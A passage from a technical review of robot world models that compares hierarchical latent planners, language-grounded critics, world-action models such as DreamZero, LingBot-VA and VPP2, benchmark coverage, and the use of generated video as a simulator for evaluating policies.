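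Assran and colleagues describe three limits. The model must infer from the image which way "left" is for the robot, and since the base of the arm is often out of view, they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. To specify the goal, the user needs a photograph of a result that doesn't exist yet. And the planner planned only a short way ahead, because errors accumulate over a rollout and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

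The third limit matters more than it appears from the table, because a person had already worked out the order of the pick-and-place task. That person supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4.

### Planning without intermediate photographs

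*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, reports that the V-JEPA 2-AC planner never succeeded at picking up and placing a cup or a box when it had only the final image, without the extra photographs. The peach task illustrates why. If the goal image shows the peach in the bowl and the gripper above it, moving the empty gripper to the bowl makes the scene look more like the goal. Reaching for the peach first takes the gripper away from the bowl, so a planner that can't look far enough ahead won't reach for it.

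The researchers added a second world model that takes longer steps. They trained it on stretches of up to four seconds, and another network compressed the commands in each stretch into a "macro-action" of four numbers. The upper planner uses this model to search for a few macro-actions that lead to the goal image. The features the model predicts after the first macro-action become a temporary goal for the lower planner, which searches for motor commands as before. Both planners replan at every step.

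| Success on a real Franka arm (%) | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| π0.5-DROID, a direct policy | 68 | 36 | not reported |
| Octo, a direct policy | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The first two rows share the same lower-level architecture and training data, so the improvement is good evidence that the second level helps. The comparison with π0.5 is less controlled because π0.5 received its goal in words, while the planner received an image. Both systems had 50 trials with each object, and their results on the cup differ by one success. However, the planner used about 1/77 as much training data.

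Hierarchical planning also helped in simulation. On Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the one-level planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17% as the distance to the goal increased from 25 to 75 steps. The two-level planner's success rate fell from 89% to 61%.

*H-JEPA* (2026) trains the levels together and gives each its own features. The upper levels drop details that change too quickly to predict over their longer steps. Its planner also beat one-level planning with less computation and chose commands closer to those in real DROID recordings. It has not yet controlled a physical robot.

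Adding a second level to a planner can lower its success rate if that level sets goals the first can't reach. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, also on Push-T. At a distance of 50 steps, a one-level planner succeeded 52.7% of the time and a simple two-level version only 38.7%. Success rose to 73.3% when the lower level received real future states as its temporary goals, so the lower level was capable enough, but the upper level was setting it bad goals.

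One remedy is to train the upper-level model to predict where the lower planner will actually end up. If a cup blocks a drawer, an ordinary upper-level model may predict an open drawer, and the lower planner then pulls the drawer into the cup. A model trained on the results of the planner's past attempts would predict that the drawer stays closed. "Cup moved aside" then scores better as the first subgoal, because the drawer can open once the cup is out of the way.

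This only works if the upper model has seen failures. He and colleagues prove that if it always predicts that the lower planner will reach its temporary goal, the score depends on the last goal alone. Intermediate goals then make no difference, and a planner with any number of levels behaves like one with a single level. With accurate upper models, a perfect world model and a perfect search, the reach grows quickly:

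*reach = H · M^K*

Here *H* is the number of steps the lowest level can plan, *M* is the number of temporary goals per level, and *K* is the number of upper levels. With 4 steps, 3 temporary goals per level and 2 upper levels, the planner could reach goals 36 steps away.

The RS-JEPA planner succeeded on 50.7% of LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated household tasks. It needed about 44 times fewer predictions per decision than V-JEPA 2-AC for the same success rate. But RS-JEPA was allowed about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of tasks, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC can operate in a new laboratory without any practice. At a minute each, those episodes would take a real robot about a week of continuous operation.

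Better predictions alone wouldn't have solved the horizon problem. He and colleagues cite a result from Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks, in which distance to the goal image ranked actions reliably only when the goal was near. This was true even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. The distance between two images can be a poor guide to how much work it takes to get from one to the other.

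### Goals in words

Saying "put the peach in the bowl" is easier than photographing the result in advance, but V-JEPA 2-AC can't use the sentence because its features aren't connected to text. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by predicting in the feature space of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model already aligned with language that people use to find videos from written descriptions. The method leaves that model's weights unchanged.

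1. A program draws the robot as it would look at five future moments of a candidate movement, on a black background.
2. The embedding model's encoder turns the current image and these drawings into features.
3. A trained predictor converts them into the features of the video that would follow, including the objects.
4. The embedding model's last part reduces the predicted features to a single list of numbers, and does the same for the instruction and the current image.
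5. The planner picks the movement whose list is most similar to the instruction's.

The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results measures their similarity. If the instruction were (0.8, 0.6) and the predicted futures were (0.6, 0.8) for lifting the peach and (1, 0) for lifting the lemon, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.80, and the robot would lift the peach. Real lists contain many more numbers. The predictor learns only from video and robot movements, with no written descriptions.

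The first test, WISER, measures whether a planner understands new instructions. The simulated robot has to put one of four cubes on one of three pictures, and the instructions may require knowledge of animals, food or landmarks. All 12 movements appear in the training demonstrations, so the planner only has to choose the right one. The planner completed 87% of 288 new tasks. Ten direct policies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations averaged 90% on the training tasks but 22% on the new ones, where the best policy reached 47%. These policies moved cubes competently but often chose the wrong cube or picture.

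Several variations help to locate the source of the success:

| Version of the planner | New WISER tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Real future features instead of predictions | 93 |
| Full system | 87 |
| Commands as numbers instead of drawings | 24 |
| Video from DreamDojo, encoded again for scoring | 17 |
| No predictor, scoring the drawings directly | 9 |

The predictor is clearly necessary, since 9% is about what one random choice among 12 movements would give. The critic matters just as much. When Li and colleagues used a smaller version of the embedding model as the critic and gave it the real futures, which are equivalent to perfect predictions, success fell to 33%. With a different video encoder as the critic, it fell to zero.

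WISER is not a demanding test of physical prediction, because every candidate is a movement that works. A separate simulated test provided no ready-made movements and used the cross-entropy method to search for a push that would move a particular cube. The robot moved the target cube by at least 3 centimetres in 153 of 300 trials and never moved another one. The planner was evidently better at selecting the correct cube than at finding a push that would move it far enough.

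In the full robot system, other software proposes 16 grasps or placements and calculates collision-free movements for them. The world model then selects the one that fits the instruction. After training on DROID and simulated recordings, the system completed all 70 trials in a realistic simulator, with instructions it had not trained on. π0.5 completed 37. V-JEPA 2-AC, which scored the same kinds of candidates using a goal image, completed 25. In all 45 of its failures, it selected the wrong object or destination.

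The system completed 55 of 60 picking and placing trials on a real Franka arm, including "pick up the tool used to clean shoes". The most informative baseline, TiPToP, has no learned world model. It uses Google's Gemini Robotics-ER to identify the object, then plans the movement geometrically. TiPToP completed 52 of the 60 real trials and 66 of the 70 simulated ones, so predicting the future did not clearly improve the success rate. However, it allowed the whole system to run on one consumer graphics processor, and scoring 16 candidates took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for TiPToP's call to a remote model.

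### Better scores from the same predictions

When a planner knocks something over, either the world model failed to predict it or the critic failed to detect it in the prediction. Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *ForeSay* by keeping the world model fixed and changing only the critic. They fine-tuned V-JEPA 2-AC on simulated demonstrations, froze it, and trained a small network on images alone to translate the world model's predicted features into the embedding space of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

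The task is to move a held object into a basket without disturbing the basket or anything else, often with obstacles in the way. A placement counts as safe if no other object moves more than a centimetre or turns more than 15 degrees. Every planner knows the exact point above the basket where it should let go. At each step it samples 500 short movements and picks the one with the highest value of

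*z(progress) + w · z(match)*

where *progress* measures closeness to the release point, *match* measures how well the predicted scene fits the goal, and *z* puts the two on a common scale. With *w* = 0.6, a direct movement with a progress of 1.2 and a match of −1.0 scores 0.6. A detour around an obstacle, with 0.7 and 0.9, scores 1.24 and wins.

The planner can compare each predicted future with a goal image or a pair of sentences. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, uses the current image to write one sentence describing how the next scene should look and another describing a contrasting scene. A prediction scores well if it is closer to the first sentence than to the second.

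| How the planner judged the predicted scene | Safe placements out of 264 |
|---|---|
| Final goal image, V-JEPA 2-AC features | 94 (35.6%) |
| Final goal image, SigLIP space | 185 (70.1%) |
| Sentences, SigLIP space | 222 (84.1%) |
| Intermediate and final goal images, SigLIP space | 228 (86.4%) |

The predictions came from the same model in every row, so the original planner was not using all the information its world model supplied. One reason is that obstacles cover only about 7 of the 256 cells in the feature grid. A collision changes less than 3% of the cells, so differences elsewhere can easily outweigh it. When the researchers measured distance only in the cells with obstacles, the score separated collisions from safe movements more reliably.

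The size of the gain from the SigLIP space is uncertain. In a replay test, three versions of the small network, trained the same way from different random starting points, gave between 137 and 202 safe placements, compared with 97 for the original features. Results varied less when the goal was a sentence, with 203 to 214 safe placements. Sentence goals are useful because the best goal images came from an earlier successful run in the same layout, and a robot in a new kitchen wouldn't have such a run.

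GPT-6 Luna also controlled the robot directly, using the same camera image and release point, and made 101 safe placements (38.3%). This comparison is some of the best evidence that prediction helps an agent act. In a smaller test, shuffling the scores among the candidate movements reduced safe placements from 35 to 5 out of 45, so the benefit depended on what the model predicted for each movement. However, the world model had also learned from 420 demonstrations of similar tasks. A direct policy trained on those demonstrations would have been a fairer comparison.

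The sentences were more useful for identifying a good final position than for detecting a collision on the way, presumably because each describes a single scene. Every trial took place in a simulator, with familiar objects and a known destination. When the planner had to estimate the release point from a depth camera, safe placements fell to 75.0%.

### Different video models in the same loop

*V-JEPA 2* and *ForeSay* each tested one main world model, while *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested many video generators in the same planning loop. A policy proposes several plans, a program translates them into input the generator accepts, and the generator produces views of the predicted results. A second policy then uses these views to pick a plan or answer a question.

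The four tasks, all run in simulators, are identifying a partly hidden object, finding where a photograph was taken, answering questions after exploring a building, and controlling a robot arm. The table compares the result of a 72-billion-parameter VLM acting alone with its best result in the main comparison when it had a video model.

| Task | Trials | VLM alone | With the best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
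| Identifying an object (% correct) | 551 | 50.3 | 64.8 (Runway Gen4) |
| Finding a place (% success) | 144 | 35.4 | 46.5 (adapted Wan 2.2) |
| Answering questions (score) | 184 | 45.7 | 48.6 (adapted LTX-Video) |
| Controlling an arm (% success) | 200 | 44.5 | 46.5 (adapted SVD) |

Generated views helped most when the agent needed to know what it would see from somewhere else. On the arm tasks, they added 4 successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. With the same video model, a weaker policy's success rate rose from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that only brought it level with the VLM alone.

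Zhang and colleagues draw three conclusions about what makes a video model useful. The first is that visual quality isn't enough, since success at identifying objects was more closely related to whether the video followed the agent's intended movement than to how good it looked.

Second, training on actions and their results helps more than starting from a better video generator. With such training, Wan 2.1 improved from 38.2% to 45.1% at finding places. Its accuracy at identifying objects rose from 60.3% to 63.3% as the training set grew from 400 to 80,000 examples. Each of those two accuracy scores can vary by about four points by chance, so the consistent direction across models is more convincing than the size of this gain. Runway Gen4 is an exception, because it had the best score at identifying objects with no additional training and only text as input.

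Third, more computation during planning helps. When the agent used the SVD video model about 11 times per episode instead of 3, its accuracy at identifying objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

The choice of critic mattered here too. When the task was to find a place, replacing the VLM that chose between plans with a simple measure of visual similarity to the goal photograph raised success with SVD from 43.1% to 47.9% and shortened the agent's routes. In ForeSay, by contrast, plain distance to a goal image did badly, probably because knocking over a small object changes only a few patches of the view, while walking through a building changes all of it.

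The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the predictions from that of the extra deliberation. In the test of critics, the VLM-only baseline had no second policy to compare its plans. A better baseline would have a second policy choose between the same plans without seeing predicted images.

### A humanoid robot that plans with video

*WB-RSI* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses video prediction as part of a larger system for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The system records what worked before and turns the robot's body to find objects that are out of view. When it has no suitable skill to reuse, it generates a video for each of several possible movements and chooses the movement whose video shows the most progress. If no video shows clear progress, it queries a language model for help.

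On the real robot, the system succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, with 20 trials for each of five tasks, such as moving a box from the floor to a table. The best competing system succeeded in 81, the best policies that output actions together with video in 74, and the best direct policy in 71.

Planning probably accounts for little of that lead. The researchers measured its effect only in simulation, where the system completed 18 of 20 tasks with planning and 17 without. Planning also halved the amount of text the language model had to process and cut the average time from 138 to 120 seconds. On ten less familiar layouts, it again added one success, but the robot took 89 seconds instead of 65. Turning to look for objects mattered far more, since success on one simulated task fell from 100% to 30% without it.

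After ten rounds of practice on that task, the robot completed all 30 test trials without generating any video, because it had stored the good movements that planning had helped it find and could reuse them. Without planning in the practice rounds, it completed 27. For a task that a robot repeats often, prediction may be most useful for finding a good movement the first time.

### Waiting for the planner

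Slow planning can work if nothing moves while the planner computes. At 16 seconds per command, V-JEPA 2-AC needs nearly five minutes of planning for the 18 steps of its pick-and-place task, and the early Cosmos model would need 72 minutes. The delay doesn't spoil the plan because the cup stays where it is, but a person working at the same table could spoil it by moving the cup.

The simplest way to save time is to consider fewer movements. Grounded World Model needs only 16 candidates because other software has already removed the ones that would collide or miss the object. But the planner can't choose a movement that this software didn't propose, and if all 16 grasps are bad, it can only pick the least bad one, even with accurate predictions.

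None of these planners could catch a peach that slips from the gripper. A peach dropped from ten centimetres reaches the table in about 0.14 seconds, while scoring 16 movements takes 2.5 seconds. The robot would need a faster controller to tighten its grip, or a plan that held the peach more securely from the start.

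## Robot policies that predict video and actions together

A world-action model (WAM) generates a single future, along with the motor commands that should bring it about, and the robot carries out those commands. A planner instead compares 16 or 8,000 possible futures and discards nearly all of them. A WAM needs no candidates or critic, but it has no alternative ready if its predicted future is wrong.

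### Four ways to connect video and actions

Let *o⁺* be the future frames, *a⁺* the commands for the same period, and *c* everything the robot knows beforehand: the instruction, its joint positions and the images so far. A WAM learns the joint probability *p(o⁺, a⁺ | c)*. As Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out in *OpenWAM*, one way to factor it is into a video predictor and an inverse dynamics model:

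*p(o⁺, a⁺ | c) = p(o⁺ | c) · p(a⁺ | o⁺, c)*

The other is the familiar product of a direct policy and an action-conditioned world model.

Suppose a gripper can take a peach from the left or the right. The predicted video shows a grasp from the left with probability 0.6, and the inverse dynamics model produces commands that match the video with probability 0.95. The robot then reaches from the left with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. A direct policy that chose the left with probability 0.59 would behave the same way. The generated video can't contain information about the scene that was missing from both *c* and the model's training, so it can help only by making the right commands easier to learn or compute.

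Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, sort WAMs into four designs:

- **Video first, then actions.** A video model generates the future, and an inverse dynamics model works out the commands. Li, Kim and colleagues, in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies*, leave a 14-billion-parameter video model untouched and train only the inverse dynamics model for each robot. The video part can learn from footage without commands, but its mistakes pass straight to the robot.
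- **Both at once.** A single network removes noise from the future frames and the commands together.
- **Internal features.** The action part reads intermediate values inside the video model, which doesn't have to finish the frames. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Video Prediction Policy*, took this approach. It is faster, but people can't inspect the plan.
- **Video only during training.** The model practises predicting video, then skips it when the robot runs. *Fast-WAM* (2026) introduced a well-known example. As *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) explains, a mask stops Fast-WAM's action part from using the future frames during training, so it never comes to depend on them.

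Some systems fall between these designs. LingBot-VA predicts video first, but it stops denoising about 60% of the way through and infers the commands from the still-noisy video. In simulation, cutting the denoising steps from 25 to 15 changed its success rate by only 0.02 points, so it evidently doesn't need a sharp picture to infer the commands.

### One control cycle

DreamZero, a WAM from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters, generates video and commands together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe its control cycle in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*:

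1. An encoder compresses the latest camera images. The model combines them with the instruction, the joint positions and about six seconds of earlier images.
2. The network starts with noise in place of the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 commands for that period, and removes the noise from both.
3. The robot carries out the commands at 30 a second. Meanwhile, the model starts its next prediction from a newer image.
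4. Real images replace the generated frames in the model's memory, so a mistake in one predicted video doesn't become part of the next.

On one graphics processor, with 16 denoising passes, the network took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. A robot waiting for each prediction would have stood still 78% of the time. The researchers cut the delay to 150 milliseconds by using two newer processors, lower numerical precision and a single denoising pass. That is still slightly too slow for the robot to catch an object dropped from ten centimetres. The robot executes four or five commands during the delay, so a new plan arrives well before the old one runs out.

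When the robot cleared a table, ordinary DreamZero completed 83% of the work with four passes and 52% with one. Extra training to produce clean commands from noisy video raised the one-pass figure to 74%. Each figure has a standard error of 6 to 10 points.

LingBot-VA takes about half a second on a single workstation processor to compute half a second of movement. If the robot keeps moving during the calculation, the image is out of date by the time the new commands are ready. In simulation, LingBot-VA succeeded in 92.0% of trials when the robot waited, 74.3% when it moved without allowing for the delay, and 90.4% when it moved and the model first predicted the effect of the commands already under way. On tasks with three steps, the corresponding rates were 90.4%, 32.9% and 85.6%. Prediction while acting clearly helps here, but it does so by compensating for the model's computing time.

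### Trials on real robots

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling an AgiBot G1, and a separate version on DROID for a Franka arm. Every test used new places and objects. The "new tasks" below, such as untying a shoelace or taking a hat off a mannequin, were also missing from DreamZero's robot training data.

In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested LingBot-VA on making breakfast, unpacking a parcel, inserting tubes, picking up screws, and folding clothes and trousers. LingBot-VA and the direct policy π0.5 learned from the same 50 demonstrations per task.

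| Real-robot test | Trials per system | WAM | Best direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, 10 familiar tasks, AgiBot G1 | 80 | 62.2% progress | 27.4% progress |
| DreamZero, 10 new tasks, AgiBot G1 | 80 | 39.5% progress | 16.3% progress |
| DreamZero, 20 new tasks, Franka | 40 | 22.5% success | 12.5% success |
| LingBot-VA, 6 tasks | 120 | 59.2% success | 39.2% success |

Progress scores give credit for partly completed tasks, so they are usually higher than success rates. On the new Franka tasks, DreamZero made 49% progress but finished only 9 of 40 trials. The best direct policy, GR00T N1.6, finished 5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The AgiBot results are more convincing. The direct policies there had already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots, and versions without that advantage made almost no progress.

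LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 may be larger than the table suggests. The detailed results list 14 of π0.5's 20 breakfast trials as successes, although π0.5 missed at least one of the ten steps in every trial. The paper's rule requires every step for a success, so π0.5 would have no successes at breakfast and an overall success rate of 27.5%. LingBot-VA did less well at folding clothes than the paper's summary implies. It had seven successes to π0.5's six but completed less of the task on average, 48.8% against 62.9%.

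LingBot-VA differs from π0.5 in memory as well as prediction, because it keeps a record of earlier images and commands. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the robot opens an empty box on the right and then has to look in the box on the left. A policy with no record of opening the first box may open it again, however well it predicts. A video-based policy can also fail badly. Genie Envisioner, which combines video generation with an action decoder, had no successes in 80 trials on four of the six tasks.

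*Cosmos Policy* turns a pretrained video model into a robot policy. The model treats the robot's actions, the future state and an estimate of that state's value as extra video frames, according to the summary by Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *PRIME W0*. The same network can then choose actions directly or help a planner compare them. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) reports that, without a planner, the policy succeeded 67.1% of the time in simulated kitchen tasks after 50 demonstrations per task. An earlier video-based policy needed 300 demonstrations to reach 66.0%. Both policies start from video models, so the result shows progress in using these models but doesn't show an advantage over direct policies.

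### Video Prediction Policy 2

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, argue that earlier WAMs often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar scenes, which makes the robot move incorrectly. They say this happens because developers train general video models to produce good-looking video rather than to follow instructions about handling objects, and because later training on robot commands can damage what the models have learned.

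Their own system, VPP2, starts from the 14-billion-parameter video generator Wan 2.1 and trains in stages:

1. The video model learns from clips of 1 to 12 seconds, each showing one complete action by a robot or a person. It always generates 49 frames, spread evenly from the start of the action to the end. A detailed caption identifies the hand or gripper, the object and the way it moves.
2. The model then learns to predict a fixed period, eight seconds for robots, so that the frames line up with the commands. Further training lets it do this in one denoising pass instead of many.
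3. A smaller network with 0.9 billion parameters learns to produce two seconds of commands from the predicted video's internal features. The video model's original weights stay frozen early in this stage, to protect what it has learned.

The first stage is unusual. If training clips cover only two seconds, the instruction "put the peach in the bowl" may be paired with a reach, a lift or a release, depending on where the clip begins. When every clip covers the whole action, videos with the same instruction are much more similar to each other.

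VPP2 takes about 0.12 seconds to predict the video and about 0.1 seconds to produce the commands. A separate VLM can split a long request into steps and write each one in the style of the training captions.

To test the generated videos, the researchers gave several models 100 pairs of starting images and instructions, half for human hands and half for robots. A GPT-based evaluator judged whether each video followed the instruction. VPP2 succeeded on 85 and the 64-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 on 74, the reported gain of 11.0 points. With 100 pairs, this gap is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. A version of VPP2 trained on fixed-length clips succeeded on 45, so training on whole actions seems to matter more than size. That comparison is a little unfair because a fixed-length video can end before the instructed action is finished.

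The video test also used the model from the first stage, while the robot uses the faster one-pass version. Guo and colleagues show examples from the faster version but don't score it, so the 11-point lead applies only to the first-stage model.

On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, VPP2 attempted ten categories of task without task-specific training. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for π0.5 and 20.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Fast-WAM, and had the highest success rate in nine categories. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate how much of the 18.5-point lead over π0.5 could be due to chance. The researchers fine-tuned both competitors on the ALOHA recordings in VPP2's training data, but VPP2 had also trained on a much larger collection of captioned video.

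The effect of unfamiliar tasks is clearer in simulation. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks on which most recent policies succeed nearly every time. LIBERO-OOD combines the same objects, layouts and goals in new ways. All the policies below were trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Predicted future while acting | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | One quick pass | 98.8 | 63.9 |
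| Cosmos Policy | Generated with the commands | 98.5 | 10.5 |
| DiT4DiT | Internal features only | 98.6 | 6.4 |
| Fast-WAM | None | 97.6 | 9.4 |
| π0.5 | None (direct policy) | 96.9 | 26.8 |

Three of the four video-based policies did worse than π0.5 on the new combinations. Cosmos Policy, which generates a predicted future, scored 10.5%, about the same as Fast-WAM, which does not generate one. VPP2's advantage must therefore depend on more than having a predicted future, and its first training stage is the obvious candidate. VPP2 is only slightly ahead of the best alternative, Temporal Ratio, which was also designed for this problem and scored 59.4%.

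Guo and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that wrong predictions cause wrong actions, and don't test it separately. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in DreamZero, where most failures began with an error in the video, which the robot then accurately carried out. This suggests a causal link, but a network that produces both video and commands can get both wrong without one error causing the other.

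### A general language model at the controls

RoboDojo tests two-armed robots on 42 simulated tasks and reports separate scores for five abilities. Its leaderboard includes GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI that doesn't generate a video of the future before it acts.

| Success on RoboDojo (%) | VPP2 | GPT-6 Astra | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization, standard scenes | 46.4 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
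| Generalization, randomized scenes | 12.6 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Precision | 35.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Long tasks | 37.0 | 8.3 | 14.7 | 5.2 |
| Memory | 55.6 | 38.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| New instructions | 4.1 | 31.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Average of the five abilities | 32.3 | 22.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

VPP2 has the best average because it is far better at precise movements and long tasks. But GPT-6 Astra does much better when the scene changes or the instruction is new, which are the situations VPP2 was designed for. GPT-6 Astra's average is also more than three times π0.5's, so a robot evidently doesn't need a video generator to do a fair range of tasks in simulation. VPP2's 4.1% on new instructions is hard to reconcile with its results on the ALOHA robot, possibly because the real-robot system can use a VLM to rewrite instructions and the version in this table did not use one.

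Guo and colleagues used a VLM to monitor the robot's progress and choose each next step in five groups of RoboDojo tasks, with 50 trials each. Average success rose from 27.6% to 57.6%, and success in tic-tac-toe rose from zero to 38%. Predicting the next step in words and predicting the next few seconds of video seem to complement each other well.

### Changing the order on one base model

DreamZero and π0.5 differ in their base models, their training data and the way they choose actions, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of prediction. Yu and colleagues kept much more constant. All their versions of OpenWAM start from the same video model and use the same training method. They differ only in the order of generation and in whether the video and the commands can influence each other. (The project is separate from *OpenWAM* (2026), another group's toolkit of the same name.)

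| Order of generation | LIBERO average (%) | LIBERO's long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video, then commands | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Separately, with no exchange | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Both together | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Commands, then video | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Predicting video first scores highest, but only slightly. The predicted video has no influence on the commands in either "separately" or "commands, then video", yet those two versions differ by 1.2 points, twice the gap between video first and "separately". On three tasks with a pair of real Franka arms, video first and both together were nearly equal, at 92.1% and 91.9%.

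Training on robot video made a much bigger difference. Before introducing any commands, Yu and colleagues trained the base model on 14,640 hours of robot and human video and adapted it to predict strictly forward in time, which took two weeks on 32 processors. With this stage, the video-first version succeeded on 97.8% of the long tasks. Without it, the same design succeeded on 68.4%, even though it still predicted the future before every movement. The figures don't separate the effect of the footage from that of the forward-in-time adaptation.

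Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to showing that predicted video can cause the right action. They trained an inverse dynamics model on one set of tasks, froze it, and paired it with video predictors tuned to four new tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a frying pan on it. The frozen model received only the current image, the robot's position and the predicted video. It received no instruction, so information about which task to perform had to come from the predicted video.

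This worked in 84.0% of trials when the inverse dynamics model, which turns video into commands, had also trained on alternative movements from the same starting positions. With the same video predictors, the success rate was 21.5% when the model had trained only on demonstrations. A good prediction can therefore also lead to the wrong action if the inverse dynamics model hasn't trained on enough different movements. A complete policy tuned to each task still did better, at 93.0%. The video predictors came from those complete policies, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot can learn a new task from video alone.

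The alternative movements also improved a model that predicts video from commands. For each starting position, Yu and colleagues recorded the results of 16 movements and checked whether the video predicted for a movement was closest to the recording of that movement. A model trained on demonstrations alone was right 21.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so demonstrations evidently teach a model rather little about what other actions would do. A model trained on the alternatives was right 71.3% of the time.

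### Skipping the video while acting

A policy that learned from video but doesn't generate any while acting would save most of the computing time. *Fast-WAM* reports that such a policy stays competitive with versions that generate future video before acting, while removing video prediction from training hurts performance much more. OpenWAM's version with no exchange also suggests that video generation can be skipped while acting, since the robot's commands would be the same without it.

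LingBot-VA's results seem to contradict this. They show that LingBot-VA depends on its video predictions, but a policy designed differently may not need them. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 92.9% to 48.3% when Li and colleagues removed the video-prediction stage and kept video only as an extra training signal. They conclude that explicit prediction is essential. However, π0.5 had a success rate of 82.7% on the standard RoboTwin tasks without predicting video. The reduced LingBot-VA therefore did poorly for a policy that acts without predictions, perhaps because its designers had built the action part around predicted frames. Fast-WAM's action part is trained from the start to work without them.

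Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how familiar the test tasks are. *iWAM* (November 2026) compares Fast-WAM with a policy that generates future video and then infers the commands. The two perform about equally well on tasks like those in training, but Fast-WAM does much worse on new tasks and in new environments. Standard LIBERO would not show this difference. *iWAM* also argues that a robot shouldn't need the full video even in unfamiliar settings, and proposes training a network to extract the useful part of the prediction in one step.

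VPP2's large lead over Fast-WAM on unfamiliar tasks fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because only VPP2 went through the first training stage on whole actions. Guo and colleagues could have run a cleaner test by training a Fast-WAM from their own first-stage video model and comparing it with VPP2 on the ALOHA robot.

The evidence that learning from video helps is stronger but still has gaps. Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine new tasks, without any commands. Its progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Using video of another robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so either gain alone could be due to chance. Still, the similar gains from both kinds of video are encouraging.

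More accurate video prediction doesn't automatically make a better policy either. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), extra training on video from the target setting cut a model's prediction loss 34-fold. But when the researchers trained the policy, the signal for changing the video model was still 96% as strong as before. Judged by prediction loss, the model had learned nearly everything it could from the video, yet training the policy still required different changes to it. This is another case of objective mismatch, here within a single robot policy.

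### Why benchmarks don't settle it

In their September 2026 survey, Jena and colleagues examined 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models. In 113 of them, a policy acts and is scored on completing tasks. Another 43 score predictions without any action, and only four, including World-In-World, turn predictions into actions.

Only 11 of the 160 benchmarks (7%) make an explicit comparison, meaning that the benchmark itself runs a direct policy and a world-model policy under the same rules and reports both results. Another 11 make a partial comparison, and the remaining 138 accept any kind of policy without comparing the kinds. Jena and colleagues conclude that the field can't yet measure whether prediction gives robots an advantage, or for which abilities.

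That conclusion is a little too strong, because researchers can run their own controlled comparison on a benchmark that doesn't include one. Yu and colleagues compared four versions of OpenWAM on LIBERO, one of the 138, but it was too easy to reveal differences between them. RoboDojo is harder and reports each ability separately, but the policies on its leaderboard have different base models and training data. Running the four OpenWAM versions on LIBERO-OOD, where most policies fail, would be a better test of whether predicting the future helps.

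## Use as simulators and in deployed systems

A world model can also serve as a simulator for testing or training the policy that chooses a robot's actions, if its generated video responds to commands accurately enough. Real trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, and they can be dangerous when they involve a knife or a person's hand.

### Testing a policy inside generated video

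The policy runs as usual, but the world model replaces the room and the cameras.

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, such as "put the peach in the bowl", and outputs commands for the next second or so.
2. The world model generates the video that would follow from those commands.
3. The policy receives the newest generated frames as if they came from a camera, and outputs more commands.
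4. At the end, a person or a VLM judges from the video whether the policy succeeded.

The policy's predicted success rate is the share of successes over many starting images. This use is more demanding for a world model than WorldOracle, whose commands come from recordings. When the policy chooses the commands, a flaw in one generated frame can change its next command and lead to a scene that neither the policy nor the world model has trained on. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore warns that a world model can replay recordings faithfully and still be unfit to evaluate policies.

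Suppose four policies attempt the peach task many times, on a real robot and in two simulators.

| Success (%) | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 48 | 78 |
| Policy B | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Policy C | 40 | 24 | 52 |
| Policy D | 20 | 12 | 22 |

Simulator 1's estimates are off by 20 points on average, but it ranks the policies correctly. Simulator 2's estimates are off by only 7 points on average, but it swaps B and C. A developer choosing which policy to keep working on should use Simulator 1. Someone deciding whether policy A is reliable enough to sell would learn more from Simulator 2.

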